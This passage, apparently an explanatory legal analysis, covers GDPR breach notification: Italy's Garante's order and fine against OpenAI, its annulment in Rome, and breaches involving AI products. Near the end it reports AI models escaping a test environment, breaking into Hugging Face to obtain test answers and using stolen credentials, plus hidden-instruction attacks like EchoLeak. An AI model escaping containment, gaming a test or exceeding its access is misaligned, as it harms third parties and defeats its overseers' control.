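The Garante opened its inquiry on its own initiative after reading press reports of the breach. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. The order took effect on receipt and gave OpenAI 20 days to explain how it would comply. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT in Italy. The Associated Press (2023) reported the next day that Italy was blocking the service "in the wake of a data breach".

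The breach started the inquiry, but the order rested on other grounds. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four:

- OpenAI did not properly inform people that it was collecting and using their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
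- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, which covered privacy notices, the use of data for training, the correction of false information, age checks and a public information campaign. None of the conditions concerned the cache, the security of payment details or the missing notification, and none required OpenAI to change how it stored or protected data.

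A nine-hour bug in ChatGPT led the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to issue an order within ten days about how OpenAI trained its models. The Garante acted on press coverage and had not received a breach notification. It might have examined ChatGPT even without the breach, because the service was attracting a great deal of attention at the time.

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) had known of the breach since 23 March. Silicon Republic reports that its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said the DPC had contacted the Garante after the ban to learn more about the reasons for it. This doesn't show whether the DPC had passed on OpenAI's notification, and the Garante's reasons went far beyond the breach. But the DPC didn't send its own questions to OpenAI until 13 April, three weeks after the notification and nine days after the Garante had asked about the same breach.

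### South Korea's fine and the American inquiry

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also began an investigation in March 2023 without receiving a breach notification. According to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*, it acted on OpenAI's public notice and media reports. In July it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for failing to report the leak within 24 hours of discovering it. The Korea Times (2024) gives the same deadline and fine, which it converts to $2,829, and both newspapers put the number of affected Korean users at 687. The Asia Business Daily says the commission announced the fine on 27 July, while Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI* (2023) gives 26 July.

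The Korean deadline was 24 hours, a third of the GDPR's 72. Counting from the user's report on 20 March, OpenAI would have been about two days late even if it had sent the Korean commission a copy of its notification to the DPC on 23 March. A company that discovers a worldwide breach therefore can't plan around the GDPR deadline alone.

The commission considered OpenAI's security separately from its late report. After the expert review, it decided that OpenAI had not neglected generally expected protective measures, and it imposed no penalty for the leak itself. It recommended that OpenAI inspect its own systems and take steps to prevent a repeat. Like the Garante, it then looked beyond the breach, and found that OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English and that OpenAI had no clear representative in South Korea. The leak also led the commission to announce preliminary inspections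 of major Korean and foreign AI services, including OpenAI's competitors.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, raised the breach in a letter to OpenAI that became public in July 2023. Kerr (2023) writes for NPR that the letter referred to an incident "that OpenAI revealed in March". American Banker's *FTC investigation of OpenAI scrutinizes AI data security* reports that the FTC asked for details of the breach, although most of its questions concerned false or disparaging statements that OpenAI's models might make about people.

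### What the notification added

Users had already made the leak of chat titles public by sharing screenshots when OpenAI notified the DPC. One day later, OpenAI disclosed in a post that payment details had been exposed, and explained the fault in much more detail than Article 33(3) of the GDPR requires. It named the library, described how the connections became corrupted and gave the time of the server change that had caused the spike in cancellations.

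Other users of redis-py benefited from the post. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which companies use to check their software for known flaws, published an entry on the bug on 26 March. NVD's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) states that the entry began as a response to reports about ChatGPT, and it cites OpenAI's post. It also gives the affected versions of the library and points to a second entry on the wider problem that the first fix had missed. A confidential report to a regulator in Dublin could have warned these users only if the regulator had passed the information on.

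The notification gave the number of people potentially affected in the EU and in each member state, which the post did not. An authority could use those figures to judge how much the breach mattered in its own country. It could not do so knowing only that 1.2% of an unknown number of subscribers were at risk. The notification also gave the DPC a basis for further questions. The Garante records the dates of the DPC's exchange with OpenAI but not what OpenAI told the DPC.

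The country figures were most useful to the authorities that did not receive the notification. OpenAI gave the DPC the Italian figure of 440 on 23 March. According to the Garante's decision, OpenAI included the same figure in a letter of 19 May, eight weeks later. The letter answered questions that the Garante had sent after learning of the breach from the press.

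## Why did Italy fine OpenAI, and why did a court annul the fine?

On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million against OpenAI. Its decision, number 755, is dated 2 November, and most of it concerns how OpenAI trained ChatGPT and launched it in Europe. Only €320,000 of the fine related to the breach of March 2023. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. The judge held that the Garante had already lost the power to decide the case when it made the decision. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante of the breach.

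OpenAI notified the DPC of the breach within 72 hours, but the Garante objected that the DPC was the wrong authority. Accounts of the case often leave out this notification. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, for example, lists "an unreported data breach" among the Garante's findings.

### Why the Garante expected its own notification

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, ten months after the breach. OpenAI answered in writing in March and attended a hearing in April. Neither side disputed when OpenAI had notified the DPC or that the breach might have affected 440 people in Italy. They disagreed about which authority OpenAI had to notify.

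According to the Garante, which authorities OpenAI had to notify depended on where it was established on the day of the breach. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU that day, so the one-stop-shop did not apply, and Article 55 of the GDPR gave each supervisory authority the legal power to handle the case on its own territory. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had to notify every authority whose residents the breach had affected, including the Garante itself.

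OpenAI argued that it had been about to open its Irish subsidiary and had expected in good faith that the DPC would share the notification. According to the Court of Rome's judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, came into existence on 24 March 2023. OpenAI had filed the notification in Dublin the day before.

The Garante rejected this defence for two reasons. An establishment has to be a real and lasting operation, so registering a company is not enough, and OpenAI had not registered one by the day of the breach. OpenAI was therefore relying on a system for sharing information between authorities that did not yet apply to it. The Garante blacked out five other points of OpenAI's defence in the published text, so the company may have had stronger arguments than those made public.

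The Garante's finding leaves two questions open. One is whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all, since Article 33 exempts breaches that are unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI had rated the risk as low, and the Garante did not assess it in its finding. This gap probably matters little, because a low risk is not necessarily an unlikely one and OpenAI had acted as if the duty applied when it notified the DPC.

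When OpenAI notified the DPC, the EDPB had not yet finalised its new guidelines, and the older ones pointed companies like OpenAI to the authority in their EU representative's country. The Garante based its finding on the GDPR itself and did not discuss either version of the guidelines or say whether OpenAI had a representative. If OpenAI had one in Ireland, the older guidelines would have been a better reason to notify the DPC than its Irish subsidiary, which did not yet exist.

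OpenAI also disputed when the GDPR had started to apply to ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. It argued that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered the service and begun to use it. The Garante answered that the GDPR's application depends on the company's intention to offer a service, and that a free, easy-to-use website open worldwide showed this intention from the first day. That is debatable, because accessibility from the EU does not by itself bring a service under the GDPR. But the dispute matters more for the launch than for the breach, which happened after OpenAI had begun selling subscriptions and preparing GDPR paperwork.

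### How the Garante divided the €15 million

The Garante calculated three fines and added them up. The maximum amounts in the table are based on OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover, which the Garante put at €948,487,890.

| What the Garante penalised | Fine | Share of the total | Maximum for this type of infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training, poor privacy information and no age checks | €9,000,000 | 60% | About €37.9 million |
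| Failing to run an information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 | 37.9% | About €37.9 million |
| Failing to notify the Garante of the breach | €320,000 | 2.1% | About €19.0 million |

The €9 million covered infringements that the Garante treated as a single course of conduct. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on one of six legal bases, such as consent, a contract or the company's legitimate interests. The Garante found that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training its models before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI and its outside lawyers started documenting one on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch, and finished a first draft on 24 February. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training, which it considered a question for the DPC.

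The Garante also objected that OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English and gave no information to people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data had been used to train it. It added that before 30 March 2023, OpenAI had no way to check users' ages. It rated these infringements as highly serious, partly because of their scale. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data could have included information about almost anyone in the country.

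The Garante imposed the €5.68 million fine over one of the conditions on which it had let ChatGPT return to Italy. OpenAI had to run an information campaign on radio, television, the internet and in newspapers by 15 May 2023, and to agree the content with the Garante first. On the last day, the newspaper *La Repubblica* published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI placed notices there and in *La Stampa*. It also put a page on its website and offered to make a video with the Garante. OpenAI had not agreed any of this with the Garante in advance, and the Garante objected strongly three days later. OpenAI called it a misunderstanding and said that it had no marketing department at the time, which the Garante did not accept as an excuse. The fine over the campaign was nearly eighteen times the fine for the missing notification.

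### Why the breach accounted for so little of the fine

The €320,000 fine for the missing notification was about 0.03 per cent of OpenAI's turnover in 2023. It was 1.7 per cent of the maximum for that type of infringement, while the fine for the information campaign was 15 per cent of its maximum.

The breach fine, however, comes to about €727 for each of the 440 Italian users involved. By comparison, the €9 million fine comes to €5 for each monthly user in Italy, and South Korea's fine for late reporting of the same breach comes to about $4 for each Korean user. The Italian breach fine is therefore small relative to OpenAI's turnover but large relative to the number of people involved. It was also about twice the €158,000 that the Garante imposed on Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, for all its data-protection violations, according to Multiplayer.it's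 *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

The Garante rated the missing notification as an infringement of low seriousness and gave these reasons:

- The breach had potentially affected only 440 people in Italy.
- It resulted from a bug in an open-source library.
- The data were of an ordinary kind, not a specially protected kind such as health data.
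- OpenAI had quickly taken the service offline, fixed the bug and helped to repair the library for other users.
- OpenAI had notified an authority, although not a competent one.

Two of these reasons refer to the open-source library, although the Garante's findings had blamed OpenAI's own code. The Garante did not explain the difference. It seems to have accepted OpenAI's account of the cause when setting the fine, which is further evidence for that account.

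The Garante counted the notification in Dublin in OpenAI's favour, so OpenAI gained something by reporting to the wrong authority instead of staying silent. The Garante did not say how much this reduced the fine.

OpenAI also argued that the Garante had not shown intent or negligence, which the EU's Court of Justice requires before an authority can impose a fine. The Garante found gross negligence, on the ground that OpenAI had launched a worldwide service without taking minimum steps to comply with the GDPR. This reasoning fits the findings about training and privacy information, but it does little to show whether OpenAI was careless in choosing Dublin.

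### A different article in the order to pay

The final part of Decision 755, which orders OpenAI to pay, lists the articles the company infringed. The list includes Article 32, on the security of personal data, but not Article 33, on notification. Everywhere else the Garante treats the breach under Article 33, which it cited when it opened proceedings, devoted a section of its findings to and named in the breakdown of the fine. It had never accused OpenAI of infringing Article 32.

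This is almost certainly a clerical error, but it could mislead anyone who reads only the order. An infringement of Article 32 would mean OpenAI had failed to protect its users' data properly. The Garante made no such finding, and neither had South Korea's regulator. The judge in Rome described the infringement as one of Article 33 without commenting on the discrepancy.

### OpenAI's challenge and the suspension of the fine

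OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine, €7.5 million, within sixty days. Instead it called the decision "unreasonable" and said it would appeal, as The Star's *Italian regulator fines OpenAI 15 mln euros for personal data abuses* (2024) reported. It asked the Court of Rome to annul the fine and a new order to run a six-month information campaign, or at least to reduce the fine.

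OpenAI's challenge automatically suspended the new campaign order. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million, which it did in May. Because the guarantee protected the Garante's claim to the money while the case continued, the suspension was weak evidence of who was likely to win.

OpenAI put forward ten grounds. The first was that the Garante was not competent to decide the case, and the fourth was that it had applied Article 33 wrongly. The judge, Damiana Colla, accepted the first ground and did not examine the other nine. She ordered each side to pay its own costs because the questions were new and she had decided the case on competence alone.

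### How the Garante lost its competence

The judgment depends on the DPC having become OpenAI's lead authority while the Garante's case was still open. The DPC took on that role on 15 February 2024, when it formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as OpenAI's establishment in the EU. The Garante had opened formal proceedings twenty days earlier and issued its decision in November 2024.

The GDPR does not say what happens to a pending case when a company's establishment changes. The French and Swedish authorities had asked the EDPB about this, and it answered in *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, the role of lead authority can pass to another authority until there is a final decision. If a company from outside the EU creates its main or only establishment in a member state, every pending case moves to the authority there,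 which continues it in cooperation with the others.

The opinion is not binding law, but the Tribunale di Roma treated it as an authoritative guide to the GDPR. On the judge's reading, the Garante was entitled to open its case in January 2024 but should have sent it to the DPC in Dublin as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland in February.

The Garante had relied on the same opinion but read it more narrowly. It argued that only cases about continuing infringements, not completed ones, had to move to Ireland. Missing a deadline is a completed infringement, for example, whereas a chatbot that keeps producing false statements about people may infringe the GDPR for as long as it does so. The Garante sent the DPC its file on the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, along with other continuing matters, and kept the cases in which it considered that the infringement was complete before 15 February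 2024. It held that OpenAI had completed its infringement of Article 33 on 23 March 2023, when the 72 hours ran out.

Much of the difficulty came from one word in the EDPB's opinion, which said that the questions before it concerned "mainly" continuing infringements. The Garante took this to limit the opinion to such infringements. The judge disagreed, because "mainly" does not mean "only". In her view, the EDPB was observing that a company is more likely to move during a long infringement. A company can also move while an authority is still investigating an infringement that has ended.

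She also had practical objections. The EDPB had chosen the date of the final decision as an objective point after which a company's move no longer affects which authority is competent. Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to classify each infringement before it knew which authority could act, and the answer might be uncertain. A case with several infringements could also end up divided between two authorities, as OpenAI's had been.

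Decision 755 contains examples of this uncertainty, although the judge did not cite them. The Garante held that OpenAI had completed the infringement concerning its legal basis on 30 November 2022, the day it launched ChatGPT, but calculated the fine as if that infringement and the related ones had lasted four months, until 30 March 2023. A missing notification is also hard to classify. The duty to notify continues after the deadline, so OpenAI's infringement arguably lasted until it gave the Garante the details on 19 May 2023. Even on that view, the infringement ended long before February 2024.

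The Garante also argued that the law in force when OpenAI committed the infringements should apply. The judge answered that OpenAI's place of establishment had changed during the case, but the law had not. She added that other authorities investigating the same conduct had sent their files to Dublin after February 2024.

Some evidence supports the Garante's reading. In May 2024 the EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT noted in a footnote that authorities should transfer pending proceedings about continuing infringements. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) quotes the footnote, which does not mention completed infringements. That omission doesn't establish that authorities must keep cases about completed infringements, but it makes the Garante's position more reasonable than the judge suggested when she wrote that it had no legal basis.

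One of her supporting arguments is less convincing. She cited two rulings of Italy's Supreme Court in which the Garante's power to act depended on there being a company or a stable organisation in Italy. If that were always necessary, the Garante could not act against a foreign company with no office in the EU. Yet she had accepted that the Garante lawfully opened its case against OpenAI when OpenAI had no office there.

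### Whether Ireland can decide the case instead

The judge held that the case belonged to the Irish DPC, not the Garante. It is less clear that the DPC can penalise conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that it probably cannot, because a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment and so should not reach back to a time when there was none. If they are right, the judgment leaves no authority able to penalise what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT.

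They apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no establishment in the EU. If DeepSeek set up an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, that fine would be invalid and every other pending case would also fail. A company could therefore wait to see how serious the investigations were before choosing a lead authority.

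The judge spent several paragraphs explaining why she rejected the distinction between completed and continuing infringements, so their claim that the court erased it without examining it goes too far. She did not, however, explain how the DPC's competence could extend to the earlier period. The EDPB's opinion partly answers this by saying that every pending case will move to the new lead authority and continue there, which would make little sense if that authority could not decide it. The opinion is also meant to reduce the risk that no authority considers itself responsible.

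The judge also noted, citing the EU Court of Justice's ruling on Facebook Ireland, that a national authority may become competent if the lead authority decides not to handle a case. The Garante might therefore regain the case if the DPC formally declined it. The judge did not say whether this would apply to infringements that had ended before the DPC became the lead authority. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the question. Its answer would bind authorities in every member state, unlike the Rome judge's ruling.

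A transfer to Dublin would be especially awkward for the issue of the missing notification. The DPC would have to decide whether to penalise OpenAI for failing to notify other authorities of a breach that OpenAI had reported on time to the DPC itself. The DPC might also have to explain what it had done with that report.

### What has happened since the judgment

There is no known public record of an appeal by the Garante, but it may have filed one. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante received the ruling on 19 March 2026 without the judge's reasons and said it could not yet decide whether to appeal. The full reasons became public on 28 May. In June, PPC Land reported that the Garante could still take the case to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court.

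The Garante has taken Decision 755 off its website. In a notice posted in its place, the Garante says it removed the text "temporarily" because of the judgment. The word suggests that the text might return, but the notice does not mention an appeal. Cross-Border Data Forum dates the removal earlier, after the suspension of March 2025. The decision is the most detailed official account of how OpenAI reported the breach, and a copy survives elsewhere.

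Less is known about what the DPC has done. It received the Garante's file on continuing matters, but the Garante had kept the question of the missing notification for itself. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no European authority other than the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period as of March 2026. The DPC may still have opened an inquiry, questioned OpenAI further or closed the matter privately.

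Nine grounds remain undecided, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models, whether the fine was proportionate, or whether the Garante had properly shown negligence. The negligence question could have mattered. In the same month, a court in Luxembourg largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but annulled its €746 million fine because the regulator had not properly assessed the company's fault.

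Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum, had doubts about the size of the Italian fine but considered the findings about the launch hard to dispute. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), describes the judgment as a procedural defeat for the Garante that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is true of the penalties, since OpenAI no longer has to pay the fine or run the campaign, but not of the law, because a later court could still agree with the Garante on every infringement.

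### Weak enforcement, or a dispute about who should have been told?

The small fine and its annulment could suggest that the duty to report breaches has little force. OpenAI failed to notify the Garante, was fined the equivalent of three hours of its revenue, and owed nothing after the annulment. If the Garante was right about the law, OpenAI also failed to notify the authority of every other member state where the breach affected people. None of those authorities had published a final decision on the matter by March 2026.

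But the small fine for the missing notification is poor evidence that the Garante was reluctant to punish OpenAI, since the same decision imposed €5.68 million for a badly handled publicity campaign and €9 million for failures at the launch. The Garante set a low amount for the missing notification because it considered that infringement minor, for reasons specific to the case. OpenAI had reported the breach on time, warned the people affected and fixed the fault. A company that had hidden a breach of medical records from every authority could not have relied on most of those reasons.

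OpenAI and the Garante appear to have disagreed mainly about whether a report to the DPC was enough. The Garante had the better argument, since the one-stop-shop depends on having an establishment in the EU. The judgment does not contradict this, because the judge decided which authority could issue a fine in November 2024, not which authority OpenAI had to notify in March 2023.

Enforcement was also slow. The Garante issued its decision twenty months after OpenAI missed the 72-hour deadline, and by then OpenAI had changed its lead authority. The judgment does not change the duty of a developer without an EU office to notify every authority concerned. But if other courts follow the judge in Rome, a developer that ignores this duty could escape a fine by setting up an EU establishment, and having it recognised, before any authority reaches a final decision.

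## Which incidents in AI products does the duty cover?

The GDPR's test for a personal-data breach can give unexpected results for AI products. Regulators treat it as a breach when an employee of a medical practice pastes patients' records into a chatbot, even if the chatbot works perfectly. But there may be no breach when strangers can find chatbot conversations through Google because the users pressed a share button.

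The GDPR doesn't require companies to say publicly whether they notified a regulator, and they rarely do. A company with no known notification may still have sent one.

### An open database at DeepSeek

In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz announced that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. Fortune (2025) reported that the database had no password and that Wiz found it "within minutes" of starting its investigation. The database contained a large volume of chat histories, and anyone who reached it had full control over its operations.

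This was clearly a personal-data breach, assuming someone could link at least some of the conversations to the people who wrote them. The missing password was a security failure, and Wiz's researchers gained access that DeepSeek had not authorised. Their good intentions affect the level of risk but not whether there was a breach. An attacker could also have altered or deleted the conversations.

DeepSeek was the controller. It had no establishment in the EU, so if it was offering its chatbot to people there, it had to notify the authority of every member state where affected people lived. Its 72-hour notification period would have started when it received Wiz's evidence.

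To rely on the exception for unlikely risks, DeepSeek would have needed good evidence, such as access logs showing that nobody except Wiz had opened the database. Without such evidence, readable chat histories create a risk for users, and a high risk for any identifiable user who had written about an illness or a debt. There is no known notification by DeepSeek. The public learned about the database from Wiz, and might never have learned about it if someone unwilling to disclose it had found it first.

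### A breach at OpenAI's supplier

OpenAI used Mixpanel, a data analytics company, to study how people used its website for developers. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel's systems and copied a dataset about some of OpenAI's users. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), the attacker got in with a fraudulent text message, and Mixpanel detected the attack on 8 November. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives the date as 9 November.

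The dataset included names, email addresses, approximate locations, user IDs and details of people's browsers. It contained no conversations, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stressed that the incident "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", but that doesn't remove its duty to notify. A controller must notify a breach of its data even if the attacker never touched the controller's servers. OpenAI had decided to collect the data and have Mixpanel analyse them, which would normally make OpenAI the controller and Mixpanel its processor.

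OpenAI says Mixpanel discovered the attack on 9 November. Mixpanel first told OpenAI that it was investigating, then shared the affected dataset on 25 November. If the first message contained only a suspicion, OpenAI could argue that it became aware of the breach on 25 November and had until 28 November to notify. If Mixpanel had already confirmed that the attacker had taken OpenAI's data, the 72-hour notification period started earlier. OpenAI has not published the date of the first message, so outsiders can't work out the deadline.

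OpenAI warned users that criminals could use the names and email addresses to write convincing fraudulent messages. It would therefore have been hard to argue that a risk was unlikely, so OpenAI had to notify a regulator, normally the Irish DPC for its European users. OpenAI did not mention a regulator in its post. It was less clear whether the risk was high enough that OpenAI also had to tell each affected person, but it contacted all of them. If the EU raises the threshold for notifying regulators to high risk, a company could decide not to report a similar breach to any regulator.

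OpenAI published its post on 26 November, one day after receiving the dataset. On 19 December it corrected the description of who was affected, adding some ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer website. The public description was therefore incomplete for more than three weeks, although OpenAI said it had already informed these users along with everyone else.

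### Staff who paste personal data into chatbots

Regulators have received many notifications of breaches in which the AI system worked as intended and an employee misused it. The Dutch data-protection authority described two of them in a warning in August 2024. In one, according to Privacy-Web, an employee of a general practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot. In the other, an employee of a telecoms company entered a file that included customers' addresses. Alston Privacy, the law firm Alston & Bird's privacy blog, notes that the general practice's employee acted against the employer's instructions.

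Similar cases followed. Lintermans's *Privacy and LLMs* says that the municipality of Eindhoven found that staff had uploaded many files about residents and employees to public AI websites, and that it notified the Dutch authority on 23 October 2025. The authority had by then recorded dozens of chatbot-related breaches that year, according to Rankiteo's *Municipality of Eindhoven*.

When an employee sends personal data to an outside company without permission, the employer's security has failed. The employer is the controller and has the duty to notify. Medical records would usually mean a high risk, so a medical practice would have to tell its patients as well as the authority. An address list is less sensitive, but the employer would still find it hard to argue that a risk is unlikely. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that employers who don't notify such breaches may face fines.

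The chatbot's developer has no duty to report these breaches and would rarely know about them, because a medical note looks much the same to the developer whether a patient or a receptionist pasted it.

The employer's own rules also affect whether there is a breach. If a medical practice tells its staff to put patients' records into a public chatbot, with no contract to protect the data and no legal basis for sharing them, the violation could be more serious than one employee's mistake. But it is harder to describe as a breach of security, because the practice authorised the disclosure. Employers that ban such use of chatbots may therefore file more notifications than employers that carelessly allow it.

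Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, describes a series of notifications from public bodies and companies in *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (1 December 2026). Some employees had used AI tools that their employers banned, and others had entered personal data into approved tools despite a rule against it. Most of the organisations had written guidelines and made staff aware of them.

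The authority concluded that written rules are often not enough. It will now look for technical safeguards at organisations that handle a lot of personal data, and for checks that the safeguards work, such as logging employees' use of AI and reviewing samples. It could see this pattern because it had many notifications to compare. But the pattern concerns how organisations manage their staff, so it is of little help in understanding how AI developers' systems fail.

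Datatilsynet also investigated the municipality of Kerteminde after press coverage in June 2026. The municipality had limited its computers to one AI tool and told staff not to enter personal data. Datatilsynet reminded the municipality to add suitable safeguards, including technical ones where necessary, and closed the case without further action.

### Attacks that use AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal, often by operating other software. On 14 September 2026 the Spanish authority, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a breach carried out with such an agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in to an organisation's system. It then searched the application for flaws without further direction,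 found one, and used it to alter personal data and access invoices. The breach therefore compromised both the integrity and the confidentiality of data.

*Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) describes the agent as acting on its own. The AEPD more cautiously wrote that a third party appeared to have used the agent as a tool to link the stages of an attack. It added that its information came from the notification and still needed analysis, and that a single report doesn't establish a trend.

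The attacked organisation was the controller and filed the notification. The company that built the language model had no duty to notify, because the attacker had not broken into its systems. Its safeguards against misuse may have failed, which would make this an AI developer incident, but the AEPD identified the model only as "a well-known language model". Even so, the case is unusual because the public learned of it through a regulator that had received a notification.

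In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had a more complicated breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an AI agent had entered the company's internal systems and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

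Whether the incident was a personal-data breach depends on what data the models accessed. A password for an automated service may not relate to any person, but an employee's login usually does. In its July statement, Hugging Face said it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. The Record reported that OpenAI did not say what data its models had accessed. If personal data were involved, Hugging Face would have had to report the breach for the data it controlled, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk.

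In 2026, Hugging Face said that it had told law enforcement, but it did not mention a data-protection authority. In an earlier breach, in 2024, an intruder may have obtained secrets that members stored on Spaces, its service for sharing AI apps. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that the company informed both law enforcement and data-protection agencies of that breach, a rare example of an AI company publicly confirming a notification. The different wording in 2026 is weak evidence that Hugging Face did not notify a data-protection authority, especially as it had not finished its assessment.

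OpenAI's position was unusual because its testing had caused a breach at another company. Articles 33 and 34 place duties on the controller and processor of the affected data, but don't require an outsider who causes a breach to report it. OpenAI also found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would notify the services' owners directly. If those accounts contained personal data, the organisations responsible for the data would have needed OpenAI's information to assess their own duties.

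Around the same time, according to Markovic, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. A configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. Again, the duty to notify any personal-data breach would have fallen mainly on the three organisations, even though the failure began with the AI developer.

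### Hidden instructions in a document

An outsider can also manipulate a company's AI assistant by hiding instructions in a document or email, as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot allowed. If the assistant then sends a user's data to the outsider, that is a breach of confidentiality, which the business using the assistant would normally have to report.

EchoLeak appears to have been a near miss, as there is no known theft of real users' data through it. The researchers and Microsoft disclosed it to the public. A successful attack of this kind could be hard to detect, because the user does nothing unusual and the assistant opens only files that it has permission to open. A business might therefore never become aware of the breach, and the 72-hour notification period would never start.

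The AEPD tried to address such risks in February 2026 with *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos*, its guidance for controllers and processors that use AI agents. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* describes the AEPD's "rule of 2", a warning against combining uncontrolled input, sensitive data and automatic action. An assistant that reads emails from strangers, has access to medical files and can send messages without approval combines all three. A business using such an assistant could reduce the danger by having an employee approve each message.

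The guidance also recommends limiting an agent's memory and logs. This protects people's privacy, but it could leave a business with less evidence of what an agent disclosed. Denmark's authority suggests logging employees' use of AI to check whether safeguards work. A business can partly satisfy both recommendations by keeping a short-lived record of the agent's actions, without the full text of every document it reads.

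### Agents that make their own mistakes

An agent can also cause a breach without an attacker. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Suppose a housing association uses a similar agent to email rent statements, and the agent sends one tenant's statement, which shows three months of unpaid rent, to another tenant with a similar name.

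If a misdirected email from a person is a breach, there is little reason to treat one from an agent differently. The agent's developer might argue that no security measure failed, because the agent used an account and permissions that the housing association had given it, but the same is true of a clerk who picks the wrong address. Organisations do notify such errors as breaches, and the AEPD has done so itself. On 2 April 2025 it mistakenly sent the wrong recipient a document whose attachments contained other people's personal information. apd.cat's *The AEPD notified a breach five months after learning about it* (2026) reports that the AEPD notified this as a security breach on 9 September.

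Deletion can be a breach too, because the definition includes accidental destruction and loss. If an agent misunderstands an instruction to tidy a database and deletes 800 tenants' records, the housing association has lost personal data by accident. If the association restores the records from a backup within an hour, the loss may be unlikely to put tenants at risk, and an entry in the breach register may be enough. Without a backup, tenants could lose proof of payments or repair requests, and the association would probably have to notify. If a manager deliberately told the agent to delete the records, there was no breach of security because the agent carried out an authorised instruction, although the manager may have broken other rules.

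Many other agent errors would not be breaches. An agent that buys the wrong train ticket may waste the user's money, but it hasn't exposed, altered or destroyed anyone's data.

The duty to notify depends on who was using the agent and for what purpose.

- **A business customer.** The housing association decides why and how to use its tenants' data, so it is the controller. Letslaw notes that, under the AEPD's guidance, the controller must also define and document how much autonomy the agent has. The association can't avoid its duty by blaming the agent.
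- **The developer as processor.** The developer must tell the association about a breach once it knows of one. It would probably notice a software fault that sent thousands of emails to the wrong people. It might never learn that one agent had confused two tenants, because only the association knows who should have received the statement.
- **A private user.** Article 2(2)(c) exempts people who use personal data for purely personal or household activities. A mother whose agent sends her son's medical letter to the wrong contact has no duty to notify anyone. A self-employed accountant whose agent makes the same mistake with a client's tax return does not benefit from the exemption.

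The developer's responsibility is least clear when a private user's agent makes a mistake. The exemption protects the mother, but not companies that supply the tools for personal activities. OpenAI's Irish company is the controller for personal ChatGPT accounts in Europe. If a faulty update made agents confuse contacts for thousands of users, OpenAI could hardly deny that its own security had failed. If one agent misread an ambiguous instruction, OpenAI could argue that the mother had authorised the message and that the agent had simply performed badly. On that view, nobody would have to notify, even though the medical letter had gone to the wrong contact.

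So far, regulators have mainly offered private users advice. The AEPD published ten recommendations in October, which cover reviewing an AI tool's permissions, memory, history and privacy settings (Zahinos Gonzalez, 2026, *Saltan las alarmas por las posibles vulneraciones de seguridad de la IA*). The question of responsibility may soon come up in practice, because the Irish DPC expects more cases involving AI agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

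### Conversations that users shared

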